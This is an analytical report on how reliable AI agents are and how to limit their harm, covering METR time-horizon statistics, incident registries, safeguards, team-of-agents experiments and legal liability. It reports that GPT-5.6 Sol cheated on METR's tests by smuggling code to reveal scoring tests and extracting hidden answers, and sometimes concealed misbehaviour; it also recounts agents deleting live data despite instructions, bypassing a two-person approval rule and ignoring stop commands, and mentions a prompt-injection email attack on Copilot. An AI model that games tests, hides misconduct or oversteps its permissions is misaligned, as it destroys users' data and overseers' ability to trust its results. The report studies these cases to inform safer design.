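The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, rises over time if k is above 1, as with a machine wearing out, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and typically about 0.6. With k at 0.6 and a 16-hour horizon, an agent has about a 12% chance of failing in the first hour and, if it gets that far, an under 3% chance of failing in the sixteenth.

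A curve with an extra number always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone would prove little. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, nevertheless gave up the constant rate as probably wrong, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The change makes long tasks look better and short ones worse. At four times its 50% horizon, an agent would succeed 6% of the time under the old assumption and 20% under the new one. To find the 99% horizon, set the success rate to 0.99 and solve for t:

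t = T × (−log₂ 0.99)^(1/k) = T × 0.0145^(1/k)

For a 16-hour horizon, the results are as follows.

| Required success rate | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two days might be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

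In Hamilton's analysis, k is even lower for people, at about 0.37. A person would therefore do better than an agent with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. The human curve implies that a person with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon of 0.6 seconds. That is hard to believe of a skilled professional, which is a reason to distrust any of these curves so far from the 50% point.

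The estimated 99% horizon also depends on the choice of curve. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. Setting the fit aside, Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible, and concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". In the 16-hour example, two curves that agreed at both 50% and 80% would differ only about twofold at 99%. A twentyfold gap therefore means that the fits already disagree at lower success rates, where METR has more data but evidently not enough to make them agree.

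Much of the measured unreliability comes from failures on easy tasks. METR found that Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial for it. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the fitted 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. METR also tried a curve that caps the success rate at 99.5%, partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. If agents have a similar ceiling, they have no 99.9% horizon, because they would fail more than one in 1,000 tasks however short the tasks were.

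Multiplying an agent's time horizon by a given factor is also harder at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. In the constant-hazard example, the 99% horizon is in that two-to-30-minute range, where a small change in an agent's success rate would change its horizon a lot.

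A falling hazard rate may reflect differences between tasks rather than agents becoming less likely to fail as they work. METR's data compare tasks of different lengths and do not record when in a task an agent failed. If a few tasks of every length contain something a model can never do, they will lower its success rate on short tasks, and that rate will then fall more slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, employers who can identify the impossible tasks might get a 99% success rate on the rest.

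### How long the remaining improvement would take

The low 99% figures do not refute the case that more capable agents will become reliable enough, because Hamilton also found that k has barely changed as models improved. Almost all the progress came from a lower hazard rate at every point in a task. If k stays the same, the 99% horizon grows exactly as fast as the 50% horizon.

Suppose horizons double every four months, slightly slower than the recent pace, and start from the 16-hour example. An agent would reach 99% on one-hour tasks in about eight months if k is 1, and in about two years if k is 0.6. Even the twentyfold disagreement between the two curves amounts to a little over four doublings, which would take a year and a half at this pace, or two and a half years at the older pace of seven months per doubling.

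With k at 0.6, however, each further "nine" of reliability (a tenfold cut in failures on tasks of a given length) requires a 50% horizon 46 times as long. That takes about 22 months if the horizon doubles every four months, so going from 99% to 99.999% would take five and a half years. The Princeton researchers expected each tenfold cut to be about as hard as the one before, and these curves have the same pattern. The disagreement is mostly over how long each cut takes and whether progress stops first. Five and a half years is a long time to extrapolate a trend whose pace changed in 2024, but hospitals and banks plan that far ahead.

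### Why the horizon has become harder to measure

METR's tasks are becoming too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. The *February 2026 progress report* (METR, 2026) called the suite nearly saturated only weeks after its release. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours, so a handful of results can move the estimate for a strong model. When METR left out tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

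Stronger models also break the rules of tests. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how it scored these runs.

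| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It believed the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

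The first row is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to trust an agent. A programmer who asks for working code and gets code that only passes the tests is less likely to notice the failure than if it were obvious. The gap between 11 hours and 270 also weakens the assumption that more capable models are more reliable. Finding the hidden tests takes considerable skill, and here the model used that skill in a way that made its results less trustworthy. METR also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, though it was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents.

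METR published its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones without a checkable answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, but models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They were still improving at work that required judgment, however. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar"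 at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

### Results from ordinary work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, have clear instructions and are scored automatically. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. But in follow-up research, it found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. Agents could therefore be years behind in one occupation and still be improving at a similar pace.

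Companies have begun to publish results from their own work, and these are less encouraging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes how coding agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They managed 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

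*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolated METR horizons are badly misleading about real work. An estimate derived from the models' general benchmark scores put the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

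Some of that gap comes from how the comparison is made. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, well past the point where METR considers its own measurements reliable. An hour's work for an OpenAI researcher who knows the code is also harder than an hour's work for METR's newcomers. And if some of the tasks that staff give agents are impossible for anyone, the agents' success rate will stay low however much they improve, an objection Naam discusses. But these differences seem unlikely to add up to a factor of more than 100, and they would not obviously explain slow growth. OpenAI's figures are the best evidence so far that an employer can't infer an agent's reliability from METR's chart, but they cover too few months to show whether the trend in real work is permanently slower.

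### What would decide between the two views

The failure rate on easy tasks would be the most informative thing to track. If greater capability does bring reliability, and horizons double every four months, an agent's failure rate on five-minute jobs should fall about 3.5-fold a year if k is 0.6, and eightfold if k is 1. If the rate levels off at, say, one in 200 while the same models take on month-long projects, reliability is a separate problem that capability won't solve. The Princeton group's finding that consistency improved little over two years of releases suggests a levelling off, but the group did not sort its tasks by length, and the newest model it tested dates from May 2026.

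A rise in k, which sets the curve's shape, would also shorten the waits calculated above, because the 80% and 99% horizons would be catching up with the 50% horizon. Ord expected k to change with Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very good 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. Hamilton's estimate of its k was much the same as for other agents. Ord was "pretty puzzled" by this and inclined to suspect noisy data.

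Answering both questions requires thousands of short, ordinary tasks rather than longer or harder ones, with people checking whether the agent did the work or only passed the test. Companies that already run agents on invoices, bookings and code reviews have records of such tasks. If they published success rates by length and type of task for each new model, an employer could see whether failures were disappearing or had only become a smaller share of a larger volume of work.

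## The case that the system around the agent decides the harm

A company that can't get a more accurate agent can still limit what the agent can do. In 2025, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen and charged about $31 to his card. If Operator had been able to search but not buy, the same misreading would have produced a list of shops.

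In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University use cases like this to argue that the form a failure takes depends less often on the model's competence than on how a company sets the agent up. They say the important factors are how much the agent does between contacts with a person, whether a contact comes before the critical step, and whether anyone can undo the result. On this view, an imperfect agent can work safely if the system around it catches, limits or reverses its errors. In the formula for expected harm, the share of uncaught errors and their severity can fall even if the error rate stays the same.

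### Lessons from older accidents

The view comes from safety engineering. In 1979, over half of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Sociologist Charles Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* traces the accident to four failures, one of them in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

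Perrow considers such accidents rare but inevitable in systems that combine two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned for. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or retract a bad decision, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. An agent with live access to a company's email, files and bank account has the same two properties on a smaller scale.

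In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and harm gets through only when the holes line up. Some holes come from mistakes by people on the spot. Others come from what Reason calls latent conditions, weaknesses left by designers and managers that may lie dormant for years. If an agent deletes a database with a password that should never have allowed deletion, the password is the latent condition. Someone could have found and replaced it beforehand, even though nobody could predict the agent's exact mistake.

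An accident can also happen when every part works as intended. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the engineer Nancy Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England whose programmers had programmed its computer to leave all controls unchanged and sound an alarm if it detected a fault. Just after catalyst entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. The computer followed its instructions, as a more reliable one would have, so the flow stayed low and the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air. Leveson argues that safety is a property of the whole plant, unlike reliability, which a single valve can have. By the same reasoning, testing a model on its own cannot show that a deployed agent is safe.

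Accident researchers disagree about how much safeguards can achieve. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) argues that extra warnings and safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow would abandon or radically redesign the most dangerous systems. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) agree that backups can backfire but reply that backups are among the least effective safeguards. Engineers can instead remove a hazard, loosen the links between parts, or add interlocks, which block a dangerous action until conditions are right. They also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident to limit the harm. Lifeboats, for example, help no matter why a ship sinks. This reply is persuasive for AI agents, because many of the best safeguards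 take a power away from the agent and so make the system simpler.

### What the incident records show

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. It separates realized harm, where someone suffered a real consequence, from demonstrated weakness. Replit's deletion of a live database counts as realized harm, while a specially written email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data counts as a demonstrated weakness because nobody documented harm to a customer.

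The core of the registry is 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. That share mostly reflects where the records came from, and it can't be read as a failure rate because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. In 242 of the cases, researchers or companies disclosed a flaw or staged a demonstration, and only three of those involved harm. The other 94 were real attacks or accidents, and 78 of them involved harm. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten websites that supplied the most records, the overall share rose to 40%.

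The share with realized harm rises steeply with autonomy, which at first sight suggests that autonomy causes harm.

| | Assistant | Needs approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
| Share with realized harm | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| Share that were real attacks or accidents | 8% | 8% | 31% | 56% |
| Share with realized harm across all 487 records, given the same mix of sources | 42% | 41% | 34% | 45% |

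The second and third rows are almost the same. Most of the assistant records are flaws that researchers published before anyone exploited them, while over half of the fully autonomous records are real events. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the figures so that each level of autonomy had the same mix of sources, most of the difference disappeared. The adjusted figures are rough, especially for agents that need approval, because those figures depend on one or two real events of each kind. The adjustment shows that this registry isn't enough to determine whether autonomy is harmful.

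The registry is more useful for showing what developers fail to test. It contains 92 failures in which nobody attacked or tricked the system, and 87 of them did harm. Only 38 of the 92 are core records, because the full registry also covers physical machines that don't use generative AI. InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases for agents are all attacks. An agent could pass every test and still delete the wrong folder during an ordinary clean-up.

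For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether any safeguard worked or failed. The registry therefore can't show how much harm better systems around the agents would have prevented. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which may have affected what they collected.

### Twelve failures at two levels of autonomy

Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public databases, covering 2016 to 2026. They classed 453 as low autonomy, where a person took part at each step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent took the lead. They found 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred at both levels. An incident could count as more than one kind.

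| Failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **During the task** | | |
| People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| People can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| People can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| People can't easily pause or restrict the agent | 45 | 36 |
| The agent goes beyond what someone asked for | 170 | 91 |
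| **After an error** | | |
| Nobody notices before the error affects something else | 114 | 38 |
| Someone notices, but too late to prevent it | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or take over fails | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| **Over time** | | |
| The agent's behaviour drifts from its role | 43 | 13 |
| Permissions spread beyond their original purpose | 16 | 28 |
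| People come to depend on the agent in unhealthy ways | 49 | 5 |

As agents become more autonomous, people more often have to correct a completed action than a wrong statement. Microsoft Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the claims returned three days after their removal. The harm was serious, but a lasting correction was at least possible. When Google's Antigravity agent tried to clear one project's temporary files, it deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

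The harm also reaches people who never used the agent. One agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore the member's place. Even the owner may be unable to stop the agent in time. A director at Meta saw an agent deleting her emails and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. By the time she reached her computer and shut it down, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200.

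The finding that all 12 failures occur at both levels is weaker than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues derived the categories from a collection in which two-thirds of the incidents were low autonomy, and broad categories can be made to fit new cases. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so some differences between the levels may come from newer products or changes in news coverage. Above all, an incident report can't show what the same model would have done in a different setting. Wang and colleagues recommend testing this by keeping the model and task the same and varying the set-up.

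### Safeguards and how they work

A written rule is a weak safeguard because it is only one of the instructions that affect what a model does. Replit's agent deleted a database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Stronger safeguards work outside the model, so they hold whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that answers questions about invoices can use a read-only login, so it can't delete a record through a misunderstanding. But companies often don't know everything a login allows. An agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the live database with an access token that the company thought was only for managing web domains. An agent that uses a person's account also gets that person's privileges, which is how Amazon's Kiro bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes.

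With separate test and live environments, an agent can work on a copy of the system, and a process it can't control moves finished changes to the live one. PocketOS gave its agent a routine job in a test environment, but the separation failed because the agent could reach a token that worked on the live system.

In a dry run, software lists what a command would do without doing it. If someone asks an agent to remove 12 old files and the dry run lists 12,000, a person or a simple program can stop the deletion. Dry runs work well for files and databases but less well for a message to a customer, since nobody can list the customer's reactions in advance.

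Spending and rate limits cap how much an agent can do in a given time. If it can pay at most 20 refunds an hour, of up to $50 each, it can't lose more than $1,000 an hour, however wrong it is. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent stuck in a loop that makes 10,000 unintended requests to another service. A limit of 100 requests would stop it after 1% of them.

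Delayed deletion hides data at once but keeps it for a set period, such as 30 days. The agent must not be able to shorten that period or reach the backups. PocketOS lost its database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. A company can delay other actions too, by holding emails for ten minutes or payments until the next morning. Some actions can't be undone, so the delay has to come before them.

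An approval step pauses the agent until a person agrees to a particular action. At one financial services firm, an agent that needed no such approval exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. But people who see hundreds of harmless requests may start to approve them without reading, which Syed and colleagues call approval fatigue. Approval steps therefore work best when they are few and cover the actions that are hardest to reverse.

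A second agent can also check the first one's plan or finished work and reject it. It is cheap to run and doesn't get bored, but it may be prone to the same mistakes, as the "CEO" agent in Anthropic's shop was.

All these safeguards take time or make the agent less useful, so the right amount depends on the job. Syed and colleagues sort uses into four tiers, from easily checked work, such as drafts a person will review, to work in healthcare, infrastructure and law where mistakes can cause irreversible harm. They warn that companies are using safeguards designed for the lowest tier in the highest ones. Limits must also withstand agents that look for ways around them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted hidden answers from METR's tests.

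### The arithmetic of layered checks

Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of tasks, and two checks each miss 10% of errors. If the checks are independent, the chance that an error gets past both is:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one task in 10,000

If both checks miss the same cases, the second catches nothing that the first let through, and the result is 0.01 × 0.1, or one task in 1,000. Most pairs of checks fall in between. The benefit of the second check depends on how often it misses errors that the first has missed.

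| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1 task in 10,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% (same blind spots) | 1 in 1,000 |

In every row, each check on its own catches 90% of errors. A company that tests the checks separately will get the same figure whether the pair lets through one error or ten per 10,000 tasks. To tell the difference, it has to run both checks on the same set of known errors and count the ones that neither catches.

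Checks can miss the same errors even when they don't share a model. If nine errors in ten are obvious and the tenth looks right to any reader, two careful reviewers together will catch 90%, the same as either would alone. A third reviewer won't help, but a different kind of check might, such as a phone call to the supplier or a program that compares an invoice with the original order.

More checks also mean more false alarms. Suppose each of the two independent checks wrongly flags 5% of correct work. In 10,000 tasks, they would catch 99 of the 100 errors but also flag about 965 tasks that were fine. Staff would see nearly ten false alarms for every real error, which is likely to cause approval fatigue. The checking system can also have its own faults. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software as a precaution. Every software problem in flight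 testing came from the system that managed the two versions.

### A test with teams of agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the one Wang and colleagues recommend. They gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model, then varied how the team was organised. They repeated this with five of Anthropic's Claude models, running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

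In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so no program could meet both goals on the test records, and the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the basic team, a project manager split the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another.

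With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they discovered fewer dangerous results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they discovered. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

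Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried a dedicated reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to focus on safety. A reviewer could approve a coder's part or send it back. Results were better when one coder was the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with safety requirements that the manager wrote down before work began.

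| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught compared with the basic team, average across models |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 percentage points (not statistically significant) |
| Safety document | 15 |
| Single agent | 24 |
| Safety lead | 26 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 |

Differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap between the single agent and the basic team. That figure is less certain than the gap itself, because the researchers assigned the arrangements but only observed the behaviour. They also used an AI model to identify the behaviour in transcripts. The model had to support its labels with quotations, but the researchers had already told it how each run turned out.

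The safety score is also limited because a team may score lower by giving more weight to cost, rather than by making more mistakes. A program that treated every patient, at $4,000 each, would catch every case. The single agent's balance between safety and cost is a reasonable standard, but it isn't the only defensible one.

The results were weaker for a second task, a program that recommends news articles while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on sepsis, had the smallest here (three points, against 12 to 17 for the other models). The document and safety lead together closed about two-thirds of the average gap, but a safety lead alone closed very little of it. Diffusion of responsibility explained only 16% of the gap, and that result wasn't statistically significant.

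These experiments are the best evidence here that an agent's surroundings matter, because changing only the arrangement had large effects on safety scores in the sepsis task. But the choice of model also mattered. It explained 5% of the variation in those scores, with the arrangement explaining a further 16%, and on the news task the model alone explained 24%. All five models came from one company, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

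The sepsis task also shows a gap in the list of safeguards. Least privilege, spending limits and delayed deletion only restrain what an agent does, so they don't help when it misses a patient. An approval step doesn't help either if the agent never proposes treatment. Someone has to check for omissions. When teams running on Mythos Preview had a safety lead, they went back to testing the whole program on patient records, much as a single agent did.

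## The case for keeping a licensed person responsible for each decision

The safety leads in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments were AI agents. If one of them approves a program that misses a patient with sepsis, nobody can suspend its licence or make it pay compensation, whereas a doctor who carelessly misses the same patient can lose money and the right to practise.

Many professional bodies and regulators want a qualified person to answer for what an agent does. Hospitals, courts and building authorities dealt with dangerous errors long before AI, through licences, duties of care, records and liability. A licence keeps unqualified people out, and a regulator can revoke it. A duty of care obliges the licence holder to act as a reasonably careful professional would, and it covers omissions as well as actions. Records show who decided what, and liability lets an injured person claim compensation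 from whoever is responsible. An agent can keep records, but it can't hold a licence, owe a duty or own the money to pay a claim.

A licensed person who checks an agent's work lowers one term in the formula for expected harm, the share of errors not caught in time. Liability gives that person and their employer a reason to check carefully.

### A chatbot's promise

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline did not accept claims after travel, according to another page of the website. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used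 "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

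Sookman (2024) points out that the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was a small step from older law on pre-programmed tools. It doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, filing neither the contract terms it relied on nor any description of how the chatbot worked. A company with better documents, or proof of careful testing, might have won.

Moffatt won even though no licensed person had signed anything, so the case supports holding companies liable more than it supports requiring a signature. Recovering the C$650.88 also took 15 months, and many customers would have given up.

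### Who signs and who pays

The rules differ widely between sectors. In the table below, "brokerage" means US firms that trade securities for customers under the supervision of FINRA, the industry's own regulator. "High-risk" is a legal category in the EU's AI Act.

| | Who must sign | Who pays for an error | Approval before use | Duty to report failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings (US) | A lawyer, or a litigant without one, signs every filing | The lawyer and usually the firm, through court penalties or a client's claim | None for the software | Lawyers must correct false statements they made to the court |
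| Clinical software (US) | A licensed prescriber authorises each prescription | The clinician or employer if careless; the manufacturer if the product was defective | FDA review for many devices; none for exempt software | Device makers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries; no such duty for exempt software |
| Brokerage (US) | A registered supervisor answers for each line of business but need not sign every decision | The firm, through customers' claims and fines | None for the software | Firms must report certain rule violations and customer complaints |
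| Engineering drawings (US) | A licensed engineer seals drawings for most public works and large buildings | The engineer and the firm, if careless | None for the software, though officials often review the drawings | No general duty for software errors |
| High-risk AI (EU, from December 2027 or August 2028) | Nobody signs each decision, but the company using the system appoints a trained overseer | The user or developer, under separate liability laws | The developer must show that the system meets the Act's requirements | Companies must report serious incidents |

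Lawyers have the clearest personal duty. Under Rule 11 of the US federal civil rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its arguments have a basis in law. If the filing cites a precedent that an agent invented, the judge can penalise the lawyer and will normally hold the firm jointly responsible. Some judges also require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they checked its output.

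The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, applied its ethics rules to generative AI in July 2024. Its Formal Opinion 512 covers competence, honesty towards courts and supervision, among other duties, and UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* describes it as the current ethical standard. Under the opinion, lawyers should verify an AI tool's output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task, so a summary of a lawyer's own notes may need less checking than a list of precedents. The opinion is guidance, and states and courts set the binding rules.

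In US medicine, a pharmacist generally needs a licensed practitioner's prescription before dispensing a prescription drug, though Utah has waived some of its rules for a trial of automated refills. The software itself may need approval. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA, which regulates US drugs and devices, gives its current interpretation of the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Software for patients generally doesn't either, according to CITI Program, a research-training provider.

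To qualify for the exemption, the software must also support a clinician's decision rather than make it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes a further condition: the developer must intend clinicians to be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that exempt software avoids the FDA's requirements both before and after it goes on sale. The doctor's review therefore replaces the regulator's. But the condition concerns what the developer intends, and a doctor with 30 patients waiting may not review a recommendation at all, in which case neither the doctor nor the FDA has checked it.

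Brokerages have more freedom to let agents act alone. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of the regulator's 2026 oversight report, applies its existing Rule 3110 to AI, so each firm needs a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. The report warns that agents may exceed their authority or take steps that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop", but doesn't require a person to approve each action. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert describes firms starting to explore agents that execute trades with varying levels of human oversight, and adds that his observations create no new rules. FINRA's 2027 report asks firms to tighten their AI controls, according to Almazora (2026) in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*.

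The rule for engineers is closer to the one for lawyers. US states generally allow engineers to seal only drawings they prepared or directly supervised. An engineer who seals an agent's bridge design after a quick look may be breaking the licensing rules even if the bridge is sound. Most states exempt engineers who work on products their employer manufactures, so an agent can help design a car part without anyone sealing the drawing. Other safety rules apply to those products, as they do to industrial plant.

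Only lawyers, prescribers and engineers normally sign each piece of work. Brokerage rules and the AI Act require companies to supervise a system, which is easier to apply than individual sign-off when an agent takes thousands of small actions a day.

### Article 14 and its postponement

The AI Act's high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and some functions of medical devices. Most agents that write software, draft a law firm's filings or pay invoices fall outside the category.

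The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, but for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

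The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The companies must also keep the systems' logs for at least six months, suspend any system they have reason to think is dangerous, and report serious incidents immediately.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU said it did this mainly because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late. Systems already in use on those dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore introduce a lending agent in November 2027 and be exempt at first. The exemption might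 not last long, because companies often replace the model inside an agent, and a regulator could treat that as a significant change.

The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, which is one of the grounds for classing an AI system as high-risk. AI that only optimises performance or automates a task no longer counts as a safety component. An agent that adjusts pumps purely to save electricity might therefore not be covered by the high-risk rules, even if a bad adjustment could cut off the water.

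### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) goes further than any of these rules. It distinguishes five levels of autonomy. At the first, a program only displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it picks which tool to use and what to enter into it. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

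The highest level of autonomy, at which an agent writes its own code, matters most to Mitchell and colleagues' argument because the agent can create functions that nobody planned for, including ones that get round its restrictions. At lower levels, developers decide which functions exist, so they can leave out the dangerous ones or block contact with outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues compared the benefits and risks of autonomy for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. For some, such as efficiency, more autonomy brought both benefits and risks, but the risks to safety, privacy and security rose with each level. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control.

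This argument is about how harm could happen and includes no measurements of how often it does. Kumar and colleagues' incident registry can't provide them either. GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior in METR's tests, where it wrote code to get around the rules, is better evidence for the argument.

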